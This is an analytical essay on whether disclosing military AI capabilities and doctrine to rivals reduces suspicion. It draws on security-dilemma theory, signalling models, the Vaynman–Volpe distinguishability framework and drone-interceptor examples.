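# Whether transparency about military AI reduces or feeds strategic suspicion

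## The security dilemma and the case for and against openness

Transparency about military AI means that a rival can learn how a state's armed forces use machine learning and autonomous systems, and what the state plans to do with them. Some of this knowledge comes from deliberate disclosure, and some reaches outsiders regardless of what the state wants. Governments and scholars disagreed about whether such knowledge makes rivals less suspicious of each other long before military AI existed, and they still do.

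A state that tells its rival only that its military uses AI reveals almost nothing, because the term covers so many uses. Marijan's *Through a Glass, Darkly* (2025) lists recruitment, training, logistics, equipment maintenance, surveillance and targeting among the current ones. Its main concern is weapons with some autonomy and software that advises on the use of force. *AI and International Security*, Puscas's study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, treats AI as a general-purpose technology found in every domain of warfare.

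Suppose a defence ministry has tested a system that detects incoming drones, decides which are hostile and sends interceptors after them, with nobody approving each shot. The rival across the border knows that something flew. What should the ministry tell the rival?

In late September 2026, the Dutch company Intelic tested software that identifies a hostile drone and directs an interceptor at it. According to LB.ua's *Нідерландська Intelic випробувала ШІ-систему перехоплення дронів і впроваджує її в Україні* (2026), a person made the final decision to launch, but the company's founder said the process could be fully autonomous. Both statements are true, and a ministry in the same position could lead with either, but a rival would draw very different conclusions from each. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported that a Swedish drone went further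 and chose and hit a target by itself, relying on a map that a human had drawn.

### How the security dilemma works

Even if the ministry wants only to protect its cities, its rival cannot be sure of that and knows that a well-defended state has less to fear from retaliation if it attacks. So the rival buys more drones. The ministry takes the purchase as a sign of hostile plans and enlarges its defences. This worries the rival further, and both sides spend a great deal without becoming safer.

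In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so both arm although neither wants conflict. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the standard account, and its best-known illustration is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. But the Germans knew that the British navy could seize their colonies and trade in any quarrel, so each side had reason to fear a fleet that the other saw as protection.

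Jervis explains the security dilemma with Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters who cooperate catch a stag, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Each hunter likes joint cooperation best, then defecting while the others stay at their posts, then everyone defecting, and last, staying at his post alone. Suppose these outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 (the numbers are illustrative, since Jervis only ranks the outcomes). A state that expects its rival to hold back with probability *p* can expect 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from holding back itself and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from arming, so it does better by holding back only if *p* is above one half. If the worst outcome is a catastrophe, worth −5 instead of 1, the threshold rises to seven in eight, and even a state that is fairly confident its rival will hold back may do better by arming.

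A British army memorandum of 1903 shows officials reasoning this way about railways near the Persian-Afghan border. Its author worked through what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. Jervis points out that the author never considered what would happen if neither built.

The claim that buying interceptors worsens the rival's opinion of the ministry needs more explanation than it usually gets. If a peaceful state and a greedy one would both buy them, the purchase is no evidence either way. Glaser (1997) raises this difficulty against Jervis in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, and takes an answer from the political scientist Andrew Kydd. The rival knows that it is harmless itself and thinks the ministry may know this too, and a state that feels safe but arms anyway looks greedy. If this is right, the most useful thing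 for the ministry to disclose may be that it is afraid, and of what, which is hardly technical information.

### Why openness might help

In the stag hunt, openness is supposed to raise *p*, each side's expectation that the other will hold back. It can also make the worst outcome, holding back while the other side does not, less damaging, because a state that can watch its rival gets warning of a betrayal. Jervis argues that states with time to respond need not react to the first ambiguous sign of a threat.

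Military transparency has a long history. The League of Nations published an Armaments Yearbook and figures on military spending, and many states became more open about their forces after the Cold War. World Politics Review's *The Decline of Security Transparency Is Making the World Less Safe* describes that trend as now in reverse. Stephen Van Evera made the boldest scholarly claim for transparency in 1999: "Anything that makes the world more transparent will reduce the risk of war." James Fearon had given part of the reasoning four years earlier. War is costly, so two states that agreed about their strength and resolve could usually find a bargain that both preferred to fighting, but imperfect information can keep them from finding it. On this view, Germany would have been less bold in 1914 had it known that Britain would fight. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, similarly argues for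 talking to Beijing about AI because telling a rival how the United States will respond to particular acts can strengthen deterrence.

Calming fear is harder than preventing miscalculation, though. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) sets out three conditions that must hold before a state will try to reassure a rival, that is, convince it that their goals are compatible. The rival must be unsure about the state's goals. Those goals must not clash too badly with the rival's, or the state will prefer to press its demands at once. And the rival must be able to protect itself in ways that hurt the state, since otherwise the state has no reason to reassure it. The drone ministry may well meet all three conditions, but so may a ministry with aggressive plans, which would also like its rival to relax. Theorists therefore emphasize costly signals, which are statements or acts that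 a dishonest sender would lose too much by imitating.

Some scholars doubt that the security dilemma explains much. Randall Schweller holds that where a greedy state exists there is no security dilemma, because other states are right to fear it. Glaser disagrees. Much of the disagreement about openness follows from this one, because people expect the truth to help if they think most rivalries rest on mistaken fear, but not if they think most rest on real conflicts of interest.

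### What a ministry can disclose, and to whom

"Telling the rival about the system" could mean at least seven things.

| What the ministry discloses | In the drone case | What the rival might do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intentions | "We will use it only over our own territory" | Take comfort, or reflect that an aggressor would promise the same |
| Doctrine | The rules for switching on automatic mode | Compare them with exercises, or learn when the defence is off |
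| Decision procedures | Who can stop a launch, and how many seconds they have | Worry less about accidental fire, or plan to overwhelm the operator |
| Test methods | How evaluators count false alarms | Credit the ministry with care, or notice which conditions nobody tested |
| Test results | The share of drones hit and of friendly aircraft misidentified | Learn how strong the defence is, or how weak |
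| Numbers deployed | Forty launchers or four hundred | Size its own forces sensibly, or start a race |
| The model itself | The trained program | Check the ministry's claims directly, or search for ways to fool it |

A promise about intentions gives away nothing that helps an attacker, but a hostile state can make the same promise just as easily. Sharing the model itself would settle many doubts about what the system can do, but Marijan warns that too much openness about how a system functions can show an enemy how to interfere with it, or how to poison its data by corrupting the examples it learns from. Governments worry about how much detail to share even on testing, where the appeal of sharing is widely recognised. As a rough standard, Lindsay (2011) suggests in *Defense Transparency* that states may keep technical details and tactics to themselves, so long as the remaining secrets are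 not large enough to cause gross miscalculation.

The audience for a disclosure also matters. When Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced on Telegram in 2026 that a new interceptor automating 95% of the interception process had passed combat tests, he spoke of protecting Ukrainian cities and scaling up what works. Interfax-Ukraine's *Shahed-destroyer drones undergo combat testing in Kharkiv region* carried the post, which Russian planners could also read. A public may want to hear that the weapon is powerful and that a person controls it. An ally has more practical questions, such as whether the system will shoot at the ally's own aircraft, while a rival wants to know what the system is for.

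A government can separate these audiences to some extent by speaking privately, and Lindsay thinks a private message between states may be more credible because it is private. However, nobody else can hold the government to what it said. Public statements may not be believed either. Israel has argued that it does not use AI to select targets in Gaza without human involvement, but it has released little about how its systems work. Marijan notes that this assurance did not satisfy people already alarmed by press reports.

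### Knowing more and trusting less

The seven kinds of disclosure bear on two different doubts. A rival may be uncertain what the ministry's forces can do, and it may be suspicious of what the state wants. Disclosure can reduce one of these doubts without reducing the other.

Suppose the rival initially sees a 30% chance that the state is hostile and does not know whether the ministry has bought a large or a small system. It thinks a hostile state would buy the large one 80% of the time, for cover against retaliation, and a state seeking only security would do so 40% of the time. The ministry then publishes the true size in a form the rival believes, and the system is large. The rival is no longer uncertain about capability, but it is more suspicious. By Bayes' rule, the chance of hostility is now 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.28), or about 46%. A small system would have lowered it to 12.5%.

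Before the announcement, the rival put the probability of a large system at 52% and a small one at 48%. Weighted by those probabilities, the two new estimates average exactly 30%, which was the rival's original estimate. The same is true of rational belief in general. Accurate information helps a rival distinguish states that deserve suspicion from those that do not, but it cannot lower suspicion on average unless the rival was too suspicious to start with. Van Evera's claim about openness and war may still hold, because making that distinction is useful in itself. But the popular hope that more information means more trust is unjustified without some evidence that the fear was exaggerated.

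### Four ways a disclosure can turn out

By the end of the 1990s a more sceptical literature had appeared. Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord pointed out that official statements compete for a rival's attention with many other channels, from the press to domestic lobbies. Lord (2006), in *The Perils and Promise of Global Transparency*, argued that growing openness does not always improve international politics. Lindsay lists the book's scenarios, in which leaks wreck diplomacy, facts deepen misperceptions, and the exposure of hostile intent makes war more likely.

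*Promoting Peace with Information* (Lindley 2006) is the most systematic early test of transparency's effects. Lindley paired each hopeful hypothesis about transparency with its opposite, then traced who learned what, and what they did next, in five crises of the Concert of Europe (the great-power forum that grew out of the Napoleonic Wars) and four UN peacekeeping missions. He found that transparency sometimes promotes peace, sometimes fails and "sometimes it makes things worse". In most of the peacekeeping evidence, a third party was reporting to people who had few other sources. A ministry describing its own weapons is practising what Lindley calls proffered transparency, which was not his main subject. Still, his cases and arguments give a fair picture of the four outcomes that a disclosure about military AI can have.

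The hope is that openness will reassure. Before Cambodia's 1993 election, some voters believed that the pencils in the polling booths contained radio beacons that would reveal their choices to satellites. UN radio told them repeatedly that the ballot was secret, and 90% of those eligible voted. The fear was false, and UN radio was a credible source with little competition on the air.

Disclosure can also cause alarm at what it reveals. In January 1815 Austria, Britain and France signed a secret treaty against Russia and Prussia, which were claiming Poland and Saxony. The British envoy showed it to the Tsar the next day, and Russia made Prussia back down. The crisis ended peacefully, but through coercion, and Lindley is clear that the new information did not calm anyone's fears. At other points in the Concert's crises, openness raised the odds of war. When Henry Kissinger mediated between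 Syria and Israel after the 1973 war, he limited what each side heard of the other's opening position for fear that both would walk away.

Soldiers tend to think of exploitation first. Lindley cites Barry Posen's argument that intrusive inspections can help an attacker by revealing the terrain and hidden defensive positions. Political leaders apply similar reasoning to a technological lead. In September 2026, as Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, President Trump said of AI in general, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes his estimate that the United States leads by at least a year.

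Finally, the rival may not believe what it hears. In Cyprus, UN peacekeepers investigated building work along the buffer zone, where the two sides could repair fortifications but not upgrade them. Each side was so suspicious that in several incidents no report from the peacekeepers could settle the matter. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge refused to accept that Vietnamese forces had left, although the UN had verified it. Lindley concludes that such efforts work best where people have little good information already and where bias has not closed their minds. Rival great powers probably fit the second condition poorly. Lindsay described the American and Chinese positions in 2011 as a standoff in which the United States said it could not trust China without more transparency, and China replied that it could not be more transparent without more trust.

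## Why observers cannot easily tell defensive from offensive military AI

Much of the difference between defensive and offensive military AI lies in software, which observers cannot easily inspect. This matters because a rival that distrusts a state's statements can still judge it by the weapons it buys. If weapons for holding territory looked different from weapons for taking it, a peaceful state could show its intentions by buying only defensive ones. Jervis thought that such a visible difference would come close to abolishing the security dilemma.

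### Jervis's four worlds

In his 1978 article, Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether offence has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own. The second is whether defensive weapons and policies look different from offensive ones (offence–defence distinguishability).

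The balance between offence and defence affects arms races. Suppose two rival states worry about each other's arms purchases, and each needs to spend only 60 cents to offset a dollar of the other's spending. A $100 million purchase leads to a $60 million response, then a $36 million one, and the race ends after about $250 million in total. If offsetting each dollar took $1.20, the race would never settle. (These figures are illustrative; Jervis makes the point without numbers.) The balance also matters in a crisis. When striking first gives an advantage, even a state that does not want war may attack, because it could lose its forces by waiting.

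Jervis combines the two variables into four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive and offensive forces look the same | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states must arm and act like aggressors | The security dilemma operates, but peaceful states may find policies that suit them all |
| Defensive and offensive forces look different | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; offensive purchases give warning | Doubly stable |

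Jervis thought that most periods of history came closest to the world in which offensive and defensive forces look alike but defence has the advantage. Europe before 1914 resembled the doubly dangerous world, though largely because its leaders misjudged their own weapons and expected attackers to win quickly. He argues that if they had understood that their technology favoured defence, they would have been living in the doubly stable world.

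An aggressor has to acquire offensive weapons before it can use them. The warning mentioned in the table depends on Jervis's assumption that this nearly always takes a fair amount of time and is hard to disguise. The assumption was reasonable for battleships and tanks.

### Reading motives from weapons

Charles Glaser developed these ideas into a theory of when states should cooperate. In *Structural Realism in a more complex world* (2003), he argues that what a state learns about its rival's motives can ease or worsen the security dilemma. In GW Research (2011), his university's magazine, he explains how a state's choice of forces can reveal those motives. A state that could have built up its arms but instead answers restraint with restraint signals that it is not greedy. Glaser was fairly hopeful about the United States and China because the Pacific and their nuclear weapons make both countries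 easy to defend, which makes restraint less risky for them.

Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, points out that when defence has the advantage, even states that plan to attack later buy defensive weapons. This makes motives hard to read in the world Jervis considered safest. Suppose a rival sees a 30% chance that its neighbour is hostile. If a hostile state would choose defensive forces 80% of the time and a security-seeking one 90%, seeing defensive forces lowers the rival's suspicion only to about 28%. If the hostile state would choose them just 20% of the time, suspicion falls to about 9%. The choice therefore reveals more when a hostile state is strongly tempted to attack, but if offence has a large advantage, a state that gives it up puts itself in danger. Montgomery concludes that states can reveal their motives safely only when offensive and defensive forces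 differ and neither has the advantage.

Other scholars doubt that weapons can be divided into offensive and defensive at all. Lieber's *Grasping the Technological Peace* uses railways, the artillery and small-arms revolution, the tank and nuclear weapons to challenge the conventional view that some innovations favour attack and others defence. In *Realists as Idealists*, Mearsheimer (2011) does not find the offence–defence balance useful and denies that states can signal their intentions in any meaningful way. Setting those objections aside, he also argues that a state surrounded by reckless powers may be wise to seek superiority and even to act aggressively, though it wants only to survive. In that case, a state's offensive weapons would be weak evidence that it is greedy.

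Jervis acknowledges that offensive and defensive weapons can be hard to tell apart. He quotes the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, who said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Anti-aircraft missiles can only hit aircraft that come within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without missiles covering the battlefield. Jervis argues that some cases are still clear. A fort cannot be used to invade, and Soviet deliveries of long-range aircraft to Egypt would have alarmed Israel more than short-range ones did.

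This seems right, provided the judgement is about particular forces in a particular place and not a class of weapon everywhere. Lynn-Jones (2001) similarly argues in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* that scholars should stop looking for a single offence–defence balance and accept that it may differ between regions and between pairs of states, though he finds many of the standard criticisms of the theory unpersuasive.

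### What a rival would need to see

The army with the drone interceptor might also have a strike drone that runs the same vision software. The program finds an object in the camera image, compares it with the categories it learned in training, and keeps it centred while the drone closes in. That object is an incoming drone for the interceptor and a truck for the strike drone. The rival would learn very little about the army's plans from the shared code, even if the ministry handed it over. It would learn more from each drone's range, the size of its explosive charge and the position of the launchers. An interceptor that can fly for ten minutes and sits beside a power station far from the border is not much of a threat to the neighbours. If the launchers are on trucks that could accompany an advancing army, the rival has to consider that the interceptors might protect an attack, as Egypt's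 air-defence missiles did in 1973.

Software that advises commanders is harder to classify. Suppose a tool merges reports from radars, satellites and drones, picks out likely targets and recommends which unit should fire, cutting the process from thirty minutes to five. The military can now respond to a missile that takes ten minutes to arrive, and it can also hit a mobile launcher that stays in one place for no more than twenty minutes. If a rival relies on such launchers to retaliate, its ability to do so is less secure, and it has more reason to fire early in a crisis. The tool therefore affects both of Jervis's variables, which are whether offense has the advantage and whether it can be distinguished from defense. A photograph of the headquarters would show only people looking at screens. To judge the tool's purpose, the rival would need to know which sensors feed it, which weapons receive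 its recommendations, who may approve an attack and what the staff rehearse. Perhaps only the rehearsals would be partly visible from outside.

A software update can make a defensive weapon offensive without the warning that Jervis counted on. Suppose a rival's officers inspect a country's interceptor drones and conclude that they recognise only other drones. A week later, the country's defence ministry could send every interceptor a program that recognises radar vehicles and flies into them, with no change in factory output or in the drones' appearance. A single inspection is therefore not enough, because the rival needs to know what the drones could become and how soon. It could ask for lasting proof that only an approved version is running, but that would require lasting access. Otherwise, it can judge the drones by features that software does not alter, such as fuel, explosive charge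 and distance from the border. Training crews for the new role may also reveal the change. Still, a cautious rival will probably rate the drones by the most threatening use their hardware permits, whatever program they run today.

### Vaynman and Volpe on military and civilian uses

States that want to limit a technology by treaty also face the problem of telling its military uses from its civilian ones. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe based a theory on this problem in 2023. CISAC's *Dual Use Deception* (2024) outlines the theory for a talk at Stanford.

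They use "distinguishability" to mean how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which is a separate question from whether the military uses are defensive. They judge it by physical features, whether military and civilian versions are developed separately, how each is deployed, and how quickly one can be converted into the other. Heavy guns and armour make warships easy to distinguish from civilian ships. Military uses of biotechnology are hard to identify because some lethal agents are microscopic and also have peaceful uses.

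Their other dimension is integration, or how widely a technology has spread through a state's armed forces and economy. Cheap technologies with many uses score high. Inspecting a highly integrated technology can reveal more than whether a state is complying. A visit to a civilian drone factory to confirm that it makes no armed drones could also show a rival how many military drones the country could build in a war and which buildings to bomb. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn much less about the host's other forces. The argument builds on a trade-off that Vaynman had earlier modelled with Andrew Coe, in which the information that proves compliance also exposes weaknesses.

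Vaynman and Volpe then coded every technology they could find that modern states have used as a weapon or weapon platform. They found 24, which they counted as 29 cases because several changed character over time.

| Telling military from civilian uses | Integration | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Low | 2: long-range rockets from 1970, and space technology before 1970 | Agreements, with few obstacles from the technology |
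| Hard | Low | 6, among them nuclear and chemical technology | Some agreements, with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope |
| Easy | High | 16, among them warships, aircraft and artillery | Many agreements, relying on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard | High | 5: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 | Almost no agreements |

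They call the last combination the "dead zone". States there need intrusive inspections to catch cheating, but allowing them is too risky. The only treaty in this zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

Rockets are the most persuasive case for the theory because missiles and space launchers became easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space launchers used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space launchers had grown larger and stayed on open pads. American analysts could now distinguish them, so the United States stopped demanding inspections and the two sides agreed to limits. Better satellites also helped, but the 1971 American intelligence estimate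 that Vaynman and Volpe cite focuses on how different the rockets had become.

### The anti-satellite talks

Space technology became harder to classify as peaceful or threatening. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American analysts were confident of spotting a nuclear weapon in orbit, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 could ban such weapons without providing for inspection. During the 1970s spacecraft became able to approach and dock with other objects, and a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also wreck it. Armed forces and businesses meanwhile came to depend on satellites for navigation, surveillance, shipping and much else.

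In 1978 the Carter administration set out to negotiate a verifiable ban on anti-satellite (ASAT) weapons, although its officials expected verification to be extremely difficult. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which was about to enter service. The Americans answered that the Shuttle would "not be used as an ASAT system in any respect". They may well have meant it, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. The Soviets also feared that the Shuttle could drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. The Americans had similar suspicions, and in 1982 the CIA thought that the Mir space station would give the Soviet military cover for research on offensive missions.

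The talks had stalled well before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. New Soviet proposals in the early 1980s also failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a full ban was impossible to verify because anti-satellite capabilities were "inherent in some systems developed for other missions". It added that inspections could disclose too much about American satellites. Another attempt between 1987 and 1989 failed too.

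In June 1979 the superpowers signed SALT II, which limited long-range missiles, while their anti-satellite talks were getting nowhere, so the general state of their relations does not easily explain the lack of progress. That comparison supports Vaynman and Volpe, though it does not rule out that the governments were simply reluctant to limit anti-satellite weapons. Some American officials may have been glad that verification was hard, since governments can use a real technical doubt as an excuse. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how opponents of nuclear test bans treated any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying.

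### Does AI belong in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone. A military AI system will probably look like its civilian counterparts, with any sign of its purpose deep in the code, so an inspector would need access to its inner workings. AI is also spreading through both armed forces and economies, so states will fear that even a limited look at one algorithm could reveal something about many other systems.

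Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states manage behaviour instead of capabilities. Two rival states might agree, for instance, that no autonomous interceptor will cross the border or fire on an aircraft with a crew. Neither would have to show the other its code, because a breach would be visible in what the drones did. But as Vaynman and Volpe admit, a state can respond only after the damage is done. Good behaviour also gives a rival limited reassurance. Years of it show that a state has kept its interceptors on its own side of the border so far, but are weaker evidence of what the same drones would do after an update on the eve of a war.

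AI is not among the 24 technologies that Vaynman and Volpe scored, however. They excluded anything that serves only as a component of a weapon or improves one, which covers much of military AI. They add that most of what they excluded would have scored as indistinguishable and highly integrated, and that states have had little to gain from restraining it anyway. Their placement of AI is therefore a prediction from their theory, and it treats AI as one technology even though its applications differ greatly in how much an outsider can see.

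Outside observers can see data centres, even though they cannot see AI code. Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, considers an agreement between the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of power and cooling, and the chip supply chain is highly concentrated. A training cluster resembles a missile silo in these respects. But the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Daley also expects that monitoring it closely would reveal how quickly a state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

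The rival might learn that a very large training run was under way without learning whether it had any military purpose. It might learn nothing about the interceptor, whose vision program may not have needed a large run. Daley himself treats training as a warning indicator, not a measure of what a model can do. Some models gain new abilities from extra computation during use.

Anyone can photograph a drone, but many small military drones look like commercial ones, which is partly why Vaynman and Volpe place drones in the dead zone from 2006 onwards. An uncrewed warship would be easier to assess because it still needs a hull, weapons and a port. Its software might be as hard to inspect as a drone's, but a rival could count the ships and measure how far they operate from home. Software that ranks targets in a headquarters has none of these outward signs, so it fits the dead zone best of all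 the systems discussed here.

Vaynman and Volpe seem to have moved towards dividing the problem this way. CISAC's summary of their 2024 talk keeps foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, in the dead zone. But it suggests it may be more productive to ask how AI changes the ratings of existing weapon platforms, which governments have a better chance of controlling. For the warship, that means asking whether autonomy makes it easier to disguise or quicker to convert to another role.

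Their ratings also cover only part of what a rival wants to know. A launcher full of drones inside an army base is plainly military, but a rival may still not know whether the drones are for stopping an attack or supporting one. A state that hopes to calm its neighbour has to address that second doubt, even though a treaty banning the weapon could ignore it. The way a state deploys its weapons may help with both doubts. The Soviet Union presumably had other reasons for putting its missiles in silos, but the silos made them easy for American analysts to recognise. A ministry could likewise keep its interceptors on fixed launchers and give them too little range to reach the border, and a rival could check most of that without seeing any code. The ministry would lose some of the flexibility that makes software-driven weapons attractive, and its interceptors could not follow the army if the front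 moved.

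## Cheap talk and costly signals of restraint

Fixed launchers may reassure a rival because the ministry gives up some flexibility by using them. But governments usually start with a public promise to use military AI responsibly, with careful testing and human judgement, and they give up very little by making it.

### Why almost every government promises responsible AI

A government that wants only to defend itself can easily promise restraint in its use of military AI, because it expects to keep the promise. A government that plans an attack also has reason to make this promise, because it wants its rival to relax, its allies to stay loyal and foreign companies to keep selling it chips. Parts of the promise may even be true, since an aggressor also needs weapons that hit the right target and stay under its control.

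In signalling models, a rival can't see whether a state is benign or hostile (its "type") and tries to infer this from what the state says and does. Cheap talk is a statement that a hostile state can make as easily as a benign one. A state's promise to use military AI responsibly is close to cheap talk.

A rival should learn little from a promise of restraint if hostile governments make it almost as often as benign ones. Suppose there are 100 benign governments and 100 hostile ones, so the rival starts with a 50% belief that the one it faces is benign. If 95 of the benign governments and 90 of the hostile ones make the promise, a government that makes it has a 95 in 185 chance of being benign, or 51%. Silence would reveal more, because only five benign governments and ten hostile ones stay silent. The rival's belief that a silent government is benign should fall to 33%. Every government therefore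 has a reason to make the promise, which is partly why it reveals so little.

Now suppose the ministry publishes the position and range of every interceptor launcher, and 60 of the benign governments would do this but only ten of the hostile ones. The rival's belief that the government is benign rises to 60 in 70, or 86%. If the ministry publishes nothing, that belief drops to 40 in 130, or 31%. Some benign governments will keep quiet because they fear the list would help an attacker, and their rivals will suspect them for it.

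The disclosure works because benign governments are six times as likely as hostile ones to make it. If hostile governments find that they can imitate it without giving up too much, and half of them do, belief that the government is benign rises only to 60 in 110, or 55%. A benign ministry would still give up the same secrets but would provide very little reassurance.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses "fakeability" to mean how hard it is to send a signal without doing what the signal is supposed to show. A hostile ministry could fake a list of its launchers by leaving out forty hidden in a forest, and its rival might catch this with satellite photographs. But the ministry could also publish an accurate list because it plans to attack with something else, and checking the list would not reveal that plan.

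### Kydd's model of trust

Offensive realists, such as Mearsheimer, doubt that benign states can show that their intentions are peaceful. They argue that a reassuring gesture is either too dangerous for a frightened benign state to make or so safe that hostile states will make it too. Kydd (2000) responds in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that reassurance can work if trustworthy states will take greater risks to achieve mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will.

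Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out Kydd's model with the following payoffs.

| | Both hold back | It arms, the other holds back | Both arm | It holds back, the other arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign state | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Hostile state | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Both types of state lose equally if the other side exploits them, but only the hostile type would rather exploit its rival than cooperate. The two states play two rounds. The first is a smaller version of the second, and each state sees what the other did in the first round before the second begins.

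If each state sees only a 20% chance that the other is benign, a benign state with only the main round to play would arm, because with these payoffs it needs at least 50% confidence to hold back. Adding a first round worth half as much changes this. A benign state that holds back expects to lose 0.2 in the first round, but it has a 20% chance of finding a benign partner and earning 2 in the main round. Its expected total is 0.2, compared with 0.1 if it arms at once. A hostile state expects only 0.1 overall if it pretends to be benign, compared with 0.2 if it arms at once. Only benign states therefore hold back in the first round, so when two of them meet they recognise each other.

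The first step separates the two types only if it is the right size. If it were worth a tenth of the main round, a hostile state would give up almost nothing by pretending and could then exploit a trusting rival in the main round. With 20% initial trust, the step must be worth between 40% and 67% of the main round. With 10% trust, the range is 20% to 25%. In general, when trust *t* is below one half, the range runs from 2*t* to 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). Distrustful states therefore need to start smaller, and they have less room for error.

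The main question for two armies might be whether to station long-range strike drones near their border. As a first step, both could keep these drones away from one stretch of it for a year. But if nothing on that stretch is worth attacking, even a hostile army will agree, so its rival will learn nothing from the agreement.

Kydd concludes that genuine security-seekers can always find a suitable series of steps, however mistrustful they are at first. He later used the model to explain how Mikhail Gorbachev's withdrawals from Europe persuaded suspicious Americans that the Soviet Union had changed. When Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory, its mechanism worked in the expected direction, and benign players identified each other most easily at intermediate stakes. But they cooperated significantly less often than the model predicts, and low initial trust reduced cooperation more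 than predicted. Even the most credible signals left players with considerable doubt. Governments also don't know each other's payoffs, so they would have to guess which range of stakes is useful.

### Four ways to pay for credibility

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to send a costly signal. They can tie their hands by arranging to suffer consequences if they break their word, for example by making a public commitment that voters will hold them to. Or they can sink costs by spending resources now that they will not get back. In Fearon's model, leaders who send either signal never bluff, and Fearon found it puzzling that real leaders sometimes do. Leaders in the model do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

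Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two signaling mechanisms differ both in when the state incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the state does afterwards. Combining these differences gives two more mechanisms. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever the state does. If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend the host, construction is a sunk cost and the yearly upkeep is an installment cost. Reducible costs come at the start, but the state can offset them by keeping its word. For example, a state threatening war might build bomb shelters, which would reduce its losses if it does fight.

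Quek tested all four on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. They also read that X's signal carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10, on a scale from costless to extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Mechanism | When X pays | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
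|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | Now, but recovers the cost by keeping its word | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the mechanisms, a low cost was no more convincing than none. This fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal weakness, since a determined state would have sent a bigger one. Only reducible costs made the threat more credible at both the low and high levels. High installment costs were not significantly more convincing than no cost, perhaps because people discount future costs.

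These scores warrant some caution. The averages in the four "no cost" conditions range from 3.11 to 4.45, even though X incurred no cost in any of them. That gap is larger than the effect of a high cost under three of the mechanisms, so the wording of the scenarios probably influenced participants a good deal. Quek also tested threats and did not ask participants to judge whether a promise of restraint was believable.

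### What AI measures would cost a hostile state

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts AI measures under Quek's four headings. It covers civilian as well as military AI, but most of its examples could apply to a defence ministry. The last column below is a judgement about how much a hostile state would lose by copying each measure.

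| Mechanism | Examples from CSET | Extra cost to a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public promises to test models | Low, unless outsiders could catch a breach and punish it |
| Sunk costs | Test facilities, licensing and registration of algorithms | Low, because an aggressor also wants weapons that work |
| Installment costs | Continuing verification, accounting for AI chips in data centres | Possibly high, if outsiders can see the results |
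| Reducible costs | More interpretable models, alternative designs for AI-enabled systems | Low for interpretable models, high for designs that rule out attack |

A measure can be expensive and still reveal nothing about whether a state is aggressive. Suppose a ministry spends $500 million on a range for testing autonomous drones. The spending is good evidence that the ministry takes reliability seriously, and a rival worried about accidental fire should welcome it. But a ministry planning an invasion would need the range at least as much, so the spending should not change the rival's view of what the drones are for. The same goes for interpretable models, whose reasoning people can inspect, because an attacker's officers would also want to know why the software chose a target.

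Public promises can be more credible if they are precise. A rival can use radar to check a promise that no interceptor will fly within five kilometres of the border, but nobody can easily prove that a government has broken a promise to be responsible. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) describes the American-led Political Declaration on military AI as neither a binding treaty nor a detailed framework for regulation. A hostile government could sign such a document at little risk.

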